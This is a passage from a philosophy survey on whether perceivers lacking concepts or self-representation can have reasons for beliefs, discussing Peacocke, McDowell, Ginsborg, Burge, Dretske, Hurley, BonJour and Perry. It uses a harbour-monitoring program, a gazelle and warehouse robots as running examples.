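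Heck also distinguishes the cup's *seeming* yellow to me from my *believing* that it seems yellow. Only the belief is about my own experience, and Heck holds that the seeming, rather than this belief, gives me a reason to believe that the cup is yellow. If so, a perceiver who never thinks about her experiences could still get reasons from them. Heck is suspicious of the idea that nonconceptual experience can affect our thinking only when we think about it, because that idea resembles older theories on which people were directly aware only of sense data and had to infer the rest from them.

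Peacocke's explanation of how an experience without concepts can make it rational to form a judgement that contains them relies on the fact that both can be correct or incorrect. Suppose a boy sees a square board mounted with one corner pointing upwards. He has no concept of symmetry, a bisector or an angle, but he sees four straight edges in a particular arrangement, and the shape looks balanced about the lines that join opposite corners. His experience is correct only if something in front of him has that shape. If the board is really a long rectangle that looks square from where he stands, his experience is incorrect, whether or not he knows any words for shapes.

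Now suppose the boy learns the concept of a regular diamond from a few examples. On Peacocke's account, part of having this concept is being willing to judge "That's a diamond" when one sees a shape in this way and has no reason to distrust one's eyes. Any shape that is as the boy's experience presents it is a diamond, so his judgement is true whenever his experience is correct. This is why the experience makes the judgement rational.

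The board is also a square, so "That's a square" would be just as true, but Peacocke denies that the boy's experience makes that judgement rational. To see the board as a square, he would have to see the shape as balanced about lines through the middles of its sides. Most people can switch between these two ways of seeing it. If either judgement is true, the other must be too, yet the experience supports only one of them, so it does more than reliably lead to true judgements. This answers part of McDowell's complaint that nonconceptual experience could only explain why a belief is *correct*.

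The boy doesn't have to know any of this theory. Peacocke compares his judgement to a logical inference. Someone who knows that the ferry is either at the pier or at sea, and that it isn't at the pier, can rationally conclude that it is at sea. There must be an explanation of why this inference can't lead from truths to a falsehood, but the person doesn't have to know it. Peacocke thinks the boy's judgement needs the same sort of explanation, although the boy doesn't *infer* it from his experience, since inference relates only conceptual contents.

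McDowell would object that the boy must be able to examine the link between experience and judgement. Peacocke agrees that a reflective thinker can do this, but thinks McDowell draws the wrong conclusion from it. The boy could ask, "Is something's looking *that way* a reason to judge that it's a diamond?" His thought has to contain the concept *that way*, but the way of looking it picks out doesn't have to be a concept, just as the thought "That ship is adrift" doesn't have to contain a ship. The boy could also tell a friend, "I think it's a diamond because it looks that way", which meets McDowell's demand that people be able to state their reasons, though Peacocke is not sure that they must be able to.

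Peacocke gives a similar answer to Brewer. The boy can move from a content that presents the board in a certain way to the judgement that the board is a diamond. Neither the content nor the judgement is about his state of mind, so he doesn't have to classify his experience first. If he wants to check the step, he can ask whether something that looks that way would be a diamond, which Peacocke regards as a question about the world.

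That last claim is not entirely convincing. Thinking about how the board *looks*, as opposed to what shape it is, seems to involve thinking about perception in some way, since a board can look different when its shape hasn't changed. But it doesn't obviously involve thinking about oneself, because a board can look a certain way to anyone who stands in the right place. And on Peacocke's account, the boy can have his reason, and rationally judge that the board is a diamond, without ever thinking about how it looks. He needs that thought only to appreciate his reason.

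Peacocke's account may not help the harbour program, because it requires the relevant contents to be part of conscious experience and not merely of processing inside the perceiver. Early stages of human vision probably have nonconceptual content too. On David Marr's theory, for example, they represent "zero-crossings", a technical notion that most sighted people have never heard of. But nobody cites a zero-crossing as a reason for a belief. If the program's states are like these, they may represent the carrier accurately without giving the program a reason to believe anything. Also, the experiences Peacocke describes give reasons for judgements, which have conceptual content by definition. So even if his account is right, it does not show that a creature without concepts can have reasons for beliefs, only that a thinker with concepts can get reasons from nonconceptual experience.

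### Two senses of "reason"

McDowell and Peacocke disagree about which experiences can be reasons, but both assume that some can. Ginsborg argues that in assuming this, they confuse two senses of "someone's reason for a belief". Suppose you believe that it has rained because the streets are wet. From your own point of view, your reason is the *fact* that the streets are wet. To check whether you have a good reason, you would look at the streets, not at your own mind. But someone explaining why your conclusion was sensible would mention a *state of mind*, your belief that the streets are wet.

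When a belief is false, there can be a reason in one of these senses but not in the other. Suppose a man wrongly believes that he left the freezer open, and concludes that the food will melt. No fact about an open freezer favours his conclusion, but his belief about the freezer still makes it reasonable. Ginsborg thinks that Davidson had this use of "reason" in mind when he said that only beliefs can be reasons for beliefs. Both of her senses concern how things are from the believer's point of view, so neither is the external sense in which the camber is a reason for the cyclist's adjustments.

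Ginsborg then claims that the use of "reason" for states of mind depends on its use for facts. A state of mind is a person's reason for a belief only if, in being in that state, she represents some fact as favouring the belief. Suppose a woman's belief that she is overweight leads her to see a doctor, who finds that her cholesterol is too high and tells her to exercise. Her belief about her weight helps cause her belief that she needs to exercise, and the contents of the two beliefs fit together, since overweight people typically need exercise. But we wouldn't call the first belief her reason for the second unless we thought she took her weight to be a reason for exercising.

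This creates a problem for McDowell, who holds that one can see that something is so without judging that it is. In one of his examples, someone sees that a sweater is brown but doesn't believe it, because she wrongly thinks that the lighting makes it impossible to tell. McDowell says that she still has a reason to believe it. Ginsborg asks what fact she could take as a reason for this belief. It can't be the fact that the sweater is brown, because anyone who took that as a reason would have to treat it as conclusive, and would therefore believe that the sweater was brown. She might take the fact that the sweater *looks* brown as a reason, and think that the bad lighting outweighs it. But McDowell wants the reasons experience gives us to include facts about sweaters, not only facts about how they look.

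He replies that the sweater's colour is *available* to her, even though she doesn't take advantage of it. Ginsborg thinks this proves too much. A dinner guest might be so absorbed in conversation that she doesn't notice a bowl of fruit in plain view. The bowl is available to her too, in the sense that she would know about it if she paid attention. If availability is enough, she also has a reason to believe the bowl is there, but only in the external sense. Ginsborg concludes that an experience can be a reason in Davidson's sense only if having it already involves taking things to be as they appear. She thinks this applies, at least in part, to other views on which experiences are reasons without being judgements, including Peacocke's.

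Her argument relies heavily on the claim that the use of "reason" for states of mind depends on its use for facts. The example of the woman and the doctor shows that a belief can cause another with a suitable content without being the reason for it, but this may have a simpler explanation. The woman believed that she was overweight, but she came to believe that she needed to exercise because a doctor told her about her cholesterol, not by thinking about her weight. If she had inferred the second belief directly from the first, we would happily call the first her reason for the second, even if we didn't know whether she also thought that the one fact *favoured* the other.

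Requiring her to have a further belief, such as that being overweight is a reason to exercise, also risks a regress. She would still have to get from her two beliefs to the conclusion, and if this step required another belief of the same kind, she would never reach the conclusion. At some point, she must be able to draw a conclusion rationally without first representing anything as a reason for it.

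Ginsborg could avoid this by saying that taking a fact as a reason is not a further belief. She describes it partly as being prepared to cite the fact in defence of one's belief, but that would exclude infants because they can't speak. It would be more plausible to require only that the subject *treat* the fact like a reason, as Sylvan suggests. The child looking for her bear could do that without speaking. On this weaker reading, Ginsborg's claim seems right, since a state that played no part in how someone thought or acted would hardly make a belief reasonable. But the claim then no longer requires the subject to think about reasons.

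On either reading, the facts that people treat as reasons are usually facts about streets and freezers, not about their own beliefs. As Dennis Stampe points out, it would take strange circumstances for the fact that I *believe* the streets are wet to be my reason to believe that it has rained. Someone might, for example, have arranged for me to get the belief only when it had rained. So Ginsborg's view may require a subject to take one fact as favouring another, but it doesn't normally require her to think about herself. The exception is someone who doubts her eyes and replaces "It's brown" with the weaker claim "It looks brown to me". A system that represents only sweaters and ships can't make that weaker claim.

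### Perceiving with no concepts at all

The boy on the quay has some concepts, even if he lacks those needed to describe the shape that he sees. Could a creature with no concepts at all have states with nonconceptual content? Peacocke named the claim that it could the Autonomy Thesis, and argued against it in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, it went as follows:

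- A creature represents places in space only if it grasps its surroundings in a minimally objective way.
- To do this, it must build up a single representation of its surroundings, keep it up to date, and identify a place as one it has met before.
- It can do this only if it represents both the layout of its surroundings and its own changing position in them.
- This takes at least a rudimentary concept of the first person.
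- Therefore, no creature without concepts represents places in space.

The survey launch shows why the third step is attractive. If the launch passes a red buoy, turns round and passes it again, its program could easily record two buoys. To record both sightings as the same buoy, the program has to take account of how far the launch has moved. The shore-based program doesn't have this problem, because its cameras don't move.

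In his 1994 reply, Bermúdez accepted that awareness of one's surroundings depends on awareness of one's own place in them, but argued that both can be nonconceptual. Peacocke was not convinced at first, but by 2002 he had accepted the Autonomy Thesis for a different reason. He now thought that a creature could do everything that spatial content requires without using any first-person notion, conceptual or not.

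A version of the launch's program could have no entry for the launch and store only how far ahead or to the side each buoy is. Whenever the propeller turns, the program shifts all these figures by the distance travelled. When a red buoy appears where the program expects the old one to be, it records that the two are the same buoy. On Peacocke's later view, a perceiver that worked like this could still represent places in space. Bermúdez thinks that a perceiver needs some awareness of its own location to do so. They came to agree that spatial content doesn't require concepts, but not on whether it requires any sort of self-awareness.

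In his 2001 paper, Peacocke also agrees with McDowell that something is missing from a creature that has only nonconceptual content. Suppose such a creature can see that three buoys are in a straight line. It can remember this, and can change its mind if the buoys look wrong from another angle. If these are its only ways of finding out whether things are in a straight line, it doesn't have the concept of being in a straight line. Someone with the concept treats being in line as a relation in the world, and is open to *any* way of discovering it, such as stretching a rope between the buoys. The creature's perceptions are about an objective world, but it doesn't conceive of that world as objective.

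Peacocke applies the same point to thoughts about oneself. Someone could see that he is under a tree, or remember that he was in front of a lake. But if perception, memory and his mental map were his only ways of finding out about himself, he couldn't make sense of the possibility that he rolled over four times while he was asleep. Peacocke concludes that such a person wouldn't have a full conception of himself as an object in the world. Having information about one's own position is therefore not enough for this conception.

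McDowell holds that a creature without concepts lacks self-consciousness, and for the same reason lacks experience of objective reality. But lacking concepts is different from lacking a concept of *oneself*, and the arguments about perception and justification concern only the first. Evans thought that someone who can think that the carrier is adrift and that the ferry is late must also be able to think that the carrier is late and that the ferry is adrift. We could extend the harbour program to recombine all its entries in this way and to test any of them by new methods. It would then have concepts on a fairly demanding view, but it might still have no entry for itself. Even if McDowell is right that the contents of experience must be conceptual, we would need a further argument to show that this program couldn't have reasons.

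His requirement that people be able to examine their reasons might provide one. The program would have to represent itself to ask "Should I trust what I see?", but perhaps not to ask "Would something that looks like that be a ship?" Peacocke thinks questions of this second kind can be enough for a thinker to appreciate her reasons, and he doesn't commit himself to the view that objective thought requires a concept of perceptual experience. McDowell thinks an objective world is present only to subjects who can ascribe experiences to themselves. Neither the argument about shades nor the argument about justification settles this disagreement. Some creatures may also represent themselves without having any concepts, as Bermúdez believes, and they might still fail McDowell's test for having reasons.

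## The view that sensitivity to evidence is enough

Melis and Monsó argue that an animal can respond to evidence without thinking about evidence. In their example, a thirsty gazelle comes to a waterhole, looks round for predators and sees none, so it believes that it is safe to drink. When something rustles in the bushes, the gazelle comes to believe that it isn't safe, and runs away. If they are right, the gazelle may have reasons for its beliefs even if it thinks only about its surroundings.

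### Treating something as a reason

Melis and Monsó call what the gazelle does unreflective responsiveness. The gazelle treats the rustle as a reason to change its mind, but doesn't represent it as a reason. The rustle is an overriding defeater, meaning evidence that a belief is false. People often respond to such evidence in the same way. For example, a man remembers leaving his phone on the dining table, sees that the table is empty, and stops believing that the phone is there. Reflective responsiveness also requires the subject to identify the evidence as evidence and assess it in thought. Melis and Monsó think that some animals can do this too, but their account of the gazelle doesn't depend on it.

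Defenders of this view start from a common account of rational belief, on which a person's belief is rational if her evidence supports it and she holds it on the basis of that evidence. People can be wrong about what their evidence is and what it supports. So a person's opinion of her evidence doesn't settle whether her belief is rational, and perhaps it can be rational even if she has no such opinion.

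Korsgaard and others accept that people form many beliefs without reflecting, but hold that a belief is rational only if its holder can reflect on it. Melis and Blakey (2025) call this view reflectivism in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*. A small child who looks for a toy in a red box and finds the box empty changes her mind in much the same way as the man who can't find his phone. But if someone asks her why she thinks the toy isn't there, she may not understand the question.

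Melis and Blakey cite a 2012 study in which Rohwer and colleagues asked children to justify their correct claims to know something. Children under five gave a suitable answer about 23% of the time, and five- to seven-year-olds 85% of the time. If the younger children can't reflect on their reasons, reflectivism implies that not only infants but also many four-year-olds, who can talk, have no reasons for their beliefs. A reflectivist could reply that these children can reflect on their reasons but are bad at explaining them.

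### Whether reflection adds authority

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that reflection adds much less than philosophers tend to think. According to Tweedt's (2015) review of the book, Kornblith holds that reflection has no special powers and isn't a different kind of process from unreflective thinking.

One of his arguments is a regress like the one facing Korsgaard's demand that we step back from our inclinations, but it concerns reliability rather than control. Suppose someone says that the harbour pilot shouldn't trust her belief about the carrier until she has checked it, because unchecked beliefs may come from unreliable processes. Her check ends in another belief, perhaps that she had a clear view. That belief may also come from an unreliable process, so she would have to check it too.

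Kornblith also relies on psychological experiments. In one, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. Someone who examines her reasons in this way may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

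However, the experiment shows that people can be wrong about *why* they prefer something, not that they are bad at judging evidence. The pilot can ask how clear the air was without first finding out what made her believe there was a ship. Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, objects that Kornblith considers only people who reflect alone. A friend in the shop might well have noticed that the stockings were all the same.

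These are good reasons to value reflection, but it doesn't follow that a system must reflect to have reasons for its beliefs. Two harbour pilots who question each other are safer than one, but a pilot who works alone can still have reasons for what she believes.

### A right to believe

Tyler Burge uses the term *warrant* for anything that gives someone the right to hold a belief. He divides warrants into justifications, which are reasons that the subject can access by reflecting, and entitlements, which she need not be able to access or understand. Begby explains in *Cognition through Understanding* that a subject can be entitled to a belief simply because she has used cognitive capacities that work well. She doesn't need the concepts of evidence or reason.

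Burge has developed this idea in most detail for perception. Suppose the pilot sees a red buoy and believes that there is a red buoy in front of her. On his account, her visual state entitles her to this belief if it meets two conditions:

- It represents what it does because of a history of causal contact between such things and the pilot or her ancestors.
- States of this type are reliably accurate in the environment where they got their content.

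The first condition helps explain why seeing a buoy gives her a right to believe it is there and imagining one doesn't. What a perceptual state represents depends on its links to accurate perception, but imagination doesn't have the function of representing things accurately. The second condition is a separate requirement. In *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, Silins mentions Burge's example of a rabbit, which can represent danger even if most of its alarms are false, as long as there has been some success in the background.

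A perceiver who meets both conditions keeps her entitlement when her surroundings change. If someone secretly put the pilot's brain in a vat and gave it the same experiences, she would still be entitled to believe there was a buoy, even though there was none. She would lose the entitlement if she had good reason to distrust her eyes.

According to Silins, this account implies that perception can give warrant without being conscious. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual areas of the brain, can respond to objects that they say they can't see. On this account, a suitable person with blindsight could be as entitled to her beliefs as anyone with normal sight. This would remove one obstacle for the harbour program, since Peacocke's account of perceptual reasons requires conscious experience. But Silins thinks that consciousness should have a larger role, and that Burge hasn't established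 that entitlement requires this sort of reliability. If Silins is right about consciousness, the program's accuracy may give it no warrant.

### Meaning as a cause

A sceptic could say that the gazelle's inner states only cause it to move, as air pressure moves a barometer's needle. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tries to explain how the *meaning* of a state can affect behaviour. He gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. If beliefs worked like this, what an animal believes would never explain what it does.

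Dretske distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from what explains why that trigger has that effect. In one of his examples, a bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, gets sick, and avoids monarchs from then on. A brain state that indicates a monarch now makes the bird turn away, and it came to have that effect *because* of what it indicates. If the bird later refuses a viceroy, a butterfly that looks much like a monarch, we can explain this by saying that the bird takes the viceroy for a monarch.

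A thermostat works differently. Its metal strip bends in the cold and switches on the heating. The bending has this effect because of what it indicates, but only because an engineer wanted to control the temperature. In plants, natural selection takes the place of the engineer. Dretske thinks selection explains why plants with a certain mechanism exist, but not why the mechanism has its effect in any particular plant.

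If engineers wrote all the harbour program's rules, the program is like the thermostat. But if it adjusts its rules whenever a tug reports whether the channel was really blocked, its states would come to turn on the light because of what they indicate, much as the bird's brain state came to make it turn away. Oddly, this makes reasons depend on the past. A copy of the finished program on a new computer would treat every ship exactly as the original does, but it wouldn't have learned anything from a tug, so on this view it would seem to lack reasons.

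Dretske's account is also mainly about why animals *act*. To apply it to the gazelle's beliefs, we would have to add that rustles came to make the gazelle believe there is danger because of what rustles indicate. This addition seems natural for an animal that has learned from narrow escapes, but not for one born afraid of rustling bushes.

### Islands of practical rationality

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can act for reasons of their own even if they lack full conceptual abilities. Someone with these abilities can take apart what she knows and use the pieces in any context. Hurley thinks that an agent can do without this if it meets two requirements:

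- Holism: what the agent does depends on its aims and perceptions together, so that it can pursue one aim by different means and use one means for different aims.
- Normativity: the agent can make mistakes, so that there is a difference between choosing a bad means to one end and choosing a good means to another.

Experiments with rats show that behaviour can be flexible in some respects and not in others. Rats keep approaching the place where food usually appears even if approaching it stops the food from coming, although they press a lever less often when pressing no longer gets them food. But if sugar has made them feel sick, they immediately become less willing to approach it, while they keep pressing a lever for it until they have encountered it again.

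Hurley also suggests that an animal may have reasons only in certain contexts. A monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C might infer that A dominates C, but be unable to make the same kind of inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Such a monkey would have what Hurley calls an island of practical rationality.

Hurley illustrates the idea with Sheba, a chimpanzee who had to point at one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got those in the other. She kept pointing at the fuller dish. When Sarah Boysen's team replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, she immediately started choosing the smaller number. Hurley prefers to say that the numerals let Sheba use a reason she couldn't use before, though they may only have helped her resist reaching for food. She prefers this explanation partly because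 three of five chimpanzees in a later experiment did just as well when one dish held sweets and the other a numeral. That should have been harder if their only difficulty had been resisting the food.

All of this concerns reasons for *action*. Hurley even grants, for the sake of argument, that reasons for belief require concepts. But we can easily state similar requirements for belief. The effect of a rustle on the gazelle should depend on what else the gazelle believes. For example, it should stay calm if it has just seen another gazelle walk into the bushes. It should also be able to be wrong about whether drinking is safe.

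### Thermostats, stomachs and plants

If responding to one's surroundings is enough for having reasons, many things that plainly lack reasons would seem to have them. Thermostats respond to cold, stomachs to food and plants to light. Melis and Monsó point out that some scientific definitions of rationality include such cases. Some biologists call it rational when starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further away, because this gets them the most energy for their effort. By the same definition, we could assess whether a digestive system is rational, and an addict would be rational if he got as much of the drug as possible. Defining rationality as whatever helps an organism survive would include plants.

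Melis and Monsó exclude these cases by asking whether the behaviour belongs to the subject as a whole. When a woman digests her lunch, her stomach reacts to the food, but she doesn't digest it because of what she believes. The harbour program also has parts, such as a routine that finds edges in the pictures. But the estimate draws on both of the program's lists and determines whether the light comes on, so in that sense it belongs to the program as a whole.

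But a thermostat as a whole also switches on the heating. To exclude it, Melis and Monsó have to rely on their point that we can explain what it does without mentioning a mind. We could probably explain the harbour program that way too, by going through its code. It is less clear why this should count against the program, because a complete description of the gazelle's nerves and muscles might not mention mental states either. Hurley thinks that such descriptions don't compete with explanations in terms of reasons. On her view, meeting the requirements of holism and normativity is what makes it right to explain an animal's behaviour by its reasons, so we need to check whether the program meets them.

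Hurley says that a thermostat has a simple kind of holism, since it does different things in different conditions to reach the same temperature. But nothing in these dispositions determines whether the thermostat has made a mistake or is aiming at another temperature. She thinks that for real mistakes to be possible, the system must be more complex, for example by predicting the effects of its possible actions, and must also have a function. A function, such as one it gets from evolution, allows what the system is supposed to do to differ from what it does. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, but doubts that having concepts would explain the possibility of mistakes any better.

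Suppose a mirage makes the harbour program's estimate rise. The program may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly detected a ship-shaped patch of light. The engineers built it to find out whether the channel is blocked, so by their standard it is wrong. But an engineer's purpose gives thermostats a standard too, and a thermostat that heats a room to 30 degrees when set to 20 is faulty. If the program differs from the thermostat here, it must be because the program is more complex. For example, it can detect that a ship isn't where it predicted and correct its list. Yet Hurley regards this sort of error as a local glitch when correcting it only helps a mechanism run smoothly, so it may not count as a mistake by the whole program.

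The program does better on flexible combination, at least in how it uses evidence. A ship across the channel has little effect on the estimate if the list shows that the ship is still turning at a good speed, but a large effect if it has stopped in a strong wind. The program's actions are far more limited. It can turn the light on or off, and if the bulb fails, it does nothing else. An engineer could let it sound a horn or radio the ferry, and have it switch to the next method if the boats kept coming. It would then have a small island of its own, though its list would still have no entry for the program itself.

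Burge draws the line differently. The review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that an amoeba's sensitivity to light and human vision lie on a continuum for anatomists, but that perceptual representation is a distinctive kind of psychological state. For Burge, an important sign of it is *constancy*, as when a ship looks the same size while its image on the eye grows. A thermostat's metal strip has nothing like this, but the harbour program does if its estimate of the carrier's length stays at 200 metres as the ship approaches the camera.

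But even if the program perceives, it may not have beliefs. Burge ties belief to general abilities for logical reasoning. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Burge assumes this without argument, and so imposes on every other state the intellectual demands he removed from perception. On a less demanding view of belief, the program is a borderline case. It fails some tests because it can do so little, and perhaps because engineers gave it its purpose, but it doesn't fail any because it lacks a representation of itself.

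### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argues that a belief can be completely reliable and still be irrational. In "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge" (1980), he imagines a man called Norman who has a reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence about whether such a power is possible or whether he has it. The power makes him believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he has no other evidence about where the President is.

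BonJour thinks Norman's belief is irrational. From Norman's point of view, it is an accident if the belief is true, since he knows of nothing that makes it likely. His power's reliability doesn't help him, because he is unaware of it. BonJour infers that to be justified in a belief, one needs access to whatever makes it likely to be true. If so, the gazelle would not be justified in beliefs it forms by hearing, since it presumably has no idea how reliable its ears are.

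But the gazelle hears a rustle, while Norman's belief just appears in his mind. If evidence has to be something the subject perceives, remembers or believes, Norman isn't responding to evidence. So he is a problem for those who think reliability is enough, but not yet for Melis and Monsó. BonJour could improve the example by giving Norman a vivid image of the President on Fifth Avenue. Most people would probably still say Norman should distrust the image.

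Alvin Goldman, a leading defender of reliabilism, offers an explanation for this in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). He doubts that Norman could have no evidence about his power. Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now, because he would often have had strange beliefs that turned out to be true. An ordinary adult also knows that people can't see what is happening hundreds of miles away. Norman would then be irrational because he ignores this evidence, not because he can't access the source of his belief. The gazelle isn't irrational in this way, because it has no such evidence about its hearing.

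Dretske's own account of entitlement gives a similar answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that, for Dretske, we have a right to beliefs we can't help forming, such as the belief that there is a bright screen ahead. But we lose this right if a responsible person with our evidence would not have formed the belief. Someone who ignores a credible source's report that the screen is only a poster has no right to believe that it is a screen. Michael Williams objects that if a challenge can take away our right to a belief, we must be able to answer challenges to have that right, which would exclude most young children. But it isn't clear why losing a right to a belief should require being able to defend it. The gazelle can lose its right to believe that it is safe when it hears a rustle, and may regain that right when the rustling stops, without giving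 any argument.

BonJour can insist that Norman has no counter-evidence, since the example stipulates this. But then we have to imagine a man who knows nothing about how people usually find things out. Nyrmoon, a character in Jack Lyons's *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009), is rather like this. He belongs to an alien species whose members develop clairvoyance as normally as humans develop sight. It seems much less irrational for Nyrmoon to trust his clairvoyance, even if he has never thought about where his beliefs come from. If this is right, Norman's problem comes from what he knows about people like himself. Because he can think about his own beliefs, he has more to justify, but it doesn't follow that creatures without this ability have no reasons.

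### Entitlement and possessed reasons

Burge would not say that the gazelle has reasons for its perceptual beliefs. He holds that young children and higher animals are entitled to such beliefs but have no reasons for them, because they lack concepts such as *reliable*, *perceptual state* and *defeating condition*.

Burge uses "reason" in a demanding sense, on which the subject must be able to think about what warrants her belief. On Sylvan's account, someone possesses a reason if she has access to a fact and competently treats it like a reason, even if she has none of these concepts. A subject can therefore lack a reason in Burge's sense and still possess one in Sylvan's. Silins points out that there are other possibilities besides entitlement and justification as he defines them. A subject might need some access to the state that warrants her belief without needing to know that it warrants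 anything.

A subject can also be entitled to a belief without possessing a reason in either sense. The pilot's entitlement to believe in the buoy depends partly on the history of human vision, which she may know nothing about. On Silins's reading of Burge, an entitled subject needs no access to what entitles her. Albert Casullo thinks that Burge requires access to the experience itself, though not to the fact that it is good enough to support the belief. He concludes that Burge's entitlement differs only in name from what William Alston had already called justification. If Casullo is right about access, the pilot has something she could treat as a reason, whereas on Silins's reading she need not.

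Burge has another argument that applies to adults as much as to animals. He thinks perceptual states are more like maps than sentences, so moving from seeing to believing isn't drawing a conclusion. The pilot normally doesn't reason her way to the belief that there is a buoy in front of her. But once she has this belief, she can draw conclusions from it, and Burge's argument doesn't rule out that the gazelle can do something similar with its belief that the bushes rustled.

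The harbour program makes two such steps. It uses the pictures to form an entry that puts the carrier across the channel, then uses this entry and others to infer that the channel is probably blocked. If these states are beliefs, the program may have at most an entitlement to the first. When it forms the second, it already has an entry for the carrier's position, and it responds to that entry correctly across a wide range of cases. That is much closer to possessing a reason, and it doesn't involve any thought about cameras, estimates or itself.

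## Whether a point of view already involves the self

The harbour program keeps its ships on a chart, and the chart would be just as accurate if the computer stood in another town. But most things that perceive do so from a particular place. When the pilot sees a buoy on the left, it is on *her* left, and when a gazelle hears a rustle close by, the rustle is close to the gazelle. Some philosophers conclude that anything that perceives and acts from a particular place represents itself as soon as it represents anything else. If they are right, no animal or robot could represent the world without representing itself, so it makes little sense to ask whether one that did could have reasons for its beliefs.

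### What the shopper didn't know

John Perry told his story of the sugar trail in "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979). An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", which refers to different things depending on who says it, where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, before Perry realised he was the messy shopper, he might also have believed that the oldest philosopher in the shop was making a mess. He was that philosopher, but if he wrongly thought that the older W. V. Quine was at the deli counter, he still wouldn't have checked his own trolley. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't have helped if he had forgotten his name. Whatever name or description we put in place of "I", he could believe the resulting sentence and still not check his trolley.

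Perry concludes that only a belief with "I" in it explains why he stopped. He doesn't think there are special first-person facts. The same fact makes "I am making a mess" true when Perry says it and "Perry is making a mess" true when anyone says it, but Perry has a special way of thinking about that fact.

Cappelen and Dever reply that Perry's example has little to do with "I". Someone waiting for Mark Twain may not get up when she hears that Samuel Clemens has arrived, although Twain and Clemens are the same man. On their view, both cases show only that we can't swap two names for one thing when we explain what people do.

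David Lewis went further than Perry. He imagined two gods who each know every true proposition about their world but don't know which of the two gods they are. Each would learn something by finding out, but there is no true proposition left to learn. Lewis inferred that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself rather than to accept a proposition. The pilot who believes that the channel is blocked ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it is blocked. If Lewis is right, every belief involves the believer. But this kind of self-ascription requires very little. We could translate every entry on the harbour program's list into Lewis's terms without changing its code, and the program would be no closer to noticing an inclination to believe something, as Korsgaard requires.

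### Thought that leaves its subject out

In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry denies that every action depends on a thought about oneself, although his supermarket story may suggest it. He imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel or talk to anyone from elsewhere. They have no name for Z-land, because they never need to tell it apart from other places. When one of them says "It's raining", the others close their windows. Her statement concerns Z-land, since rain anywhere else wouldn't make it true, but no part of the statement stands for Z-land. Perry therefore calls Z-land an "unarticulated constituent" of the statement.

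*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* calls Perry's arguments about such sentences inconclusive at best. It holds instead that "It's raining" expresses only the proposition that it is raining, which includes no particular place, and that listeners look for a place because where it rains determines who gets wet and whose carrots grow. The dispute hardly matters here, because on both views the Z-landers close the right windows without representing Z-land.

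For the same reason, a robot that carries crates along the quay can manage without representing itself. A sensor on its front measures the distance to the nearest thing ahead. The robot slows down at two metres and stops at half a metre. The reading "obstacle two metres ahead" is correct only if there is an obstacle two metres ahead of *this robot*, but the robot has no symbol for itself. It doesn't need one, because the sensor and the wheels belong to the same machine. If a technician mixed up the radio links, so that the sensor controlled another robot's wheels, the readings and the rules would be the same, but the wrong robot would stop.

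The robot needs more when it has to share what it knows. Suppose all the robots on the quay use one map, with a grid in metres. "Two metres ahead" is no use to the others, because each of them would apply it to itself. To put the obstacle on the map, the robot has to combine the distance *d* with its own position (*x*, *y*) and its heading *θ*, the angle between its direction of travel and east:

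obstacle = (*x* + *d* cos *θ*, *y* + *d* sin *θ*)

If the robot is at (10, 4) and faces east, the obstacle two metres ahead is at (12, 4). A second robot at (12, 9), facing south, will find the same obstacle five metres ahead. The two can work out which is closer and should clear it, but the first robot can do this only if it has an entry for itself as well as one for the other robot.

That entry also has to make the robot act. If the map gives the job to "robot 1" but this doesn't start robot 1's wheels, the robot is like Perry in the supermarket. It has a correct description of the machine that ought to move, but it stays where it is. Perry's two arguments are therefore compatible, because a system needs something like "I" when its information could equally well be about somebody else, but not when it could only be about itself. The gazelle's hearing is of the second kind, since it locates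 rustles only in relation to the gazelle's own head.

### Whether perception represents the perceiver

José Luis Bermúdez thinks that even simple perceivers represent themselves. In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), he starts from a puzzle about the rule that "I" refers to whoever produces it. To follow this rule, a child must know that *she* is producing the word, which is already a thought about herself. So if thinking about oneself consisted in mastering the word, nobody could learn it. In *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, De Sá Pereira (2016) traces the puzzle back to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who objected that someone who discovers herself by reflecting must already know that she is the one reflecting.

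Bermúdez breaks the circle by arguing that some first-person thoughts take neither words nor concepts. As Musholt (2015), in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, explains, he looks for three marks of self-conscious thought:

- It refers to its subject, and not by accident, as Perry's thought about the oldest philosopher did.
- It bears immediately on what the subject does.
- It is immune to error through misidentification, which means that the subject can be wrong about what she ascribes to herself, but not about whom she ascribes it to.

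He finds all three in vision and in proprioception, the sense of one's own posture and movement. If the pilot feels that her legs are crossed, she may be mistaken, perhaps because one of them is numb. But it would be very odd for her to think, "Somebody's legs are crossed, but are they mine?", though she could sensibly ask this if she saw a tangle of legs in a mirror. When she looks at a gangway, she sees where it is from where she stands and whether she could step onto it, so on Bermúdez's view her experience is about her as well as the gangway.

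If this is right, gazelles and infants are self-conscious in a basic way. Those who say that reasons require self-consciousness could then allow that such creatures have reasons, but only if awareness of one's body and position were enough. Korsgaard and Marcus require awareness of one's attitudes, which feeling that one's legs are crossed does not provide.

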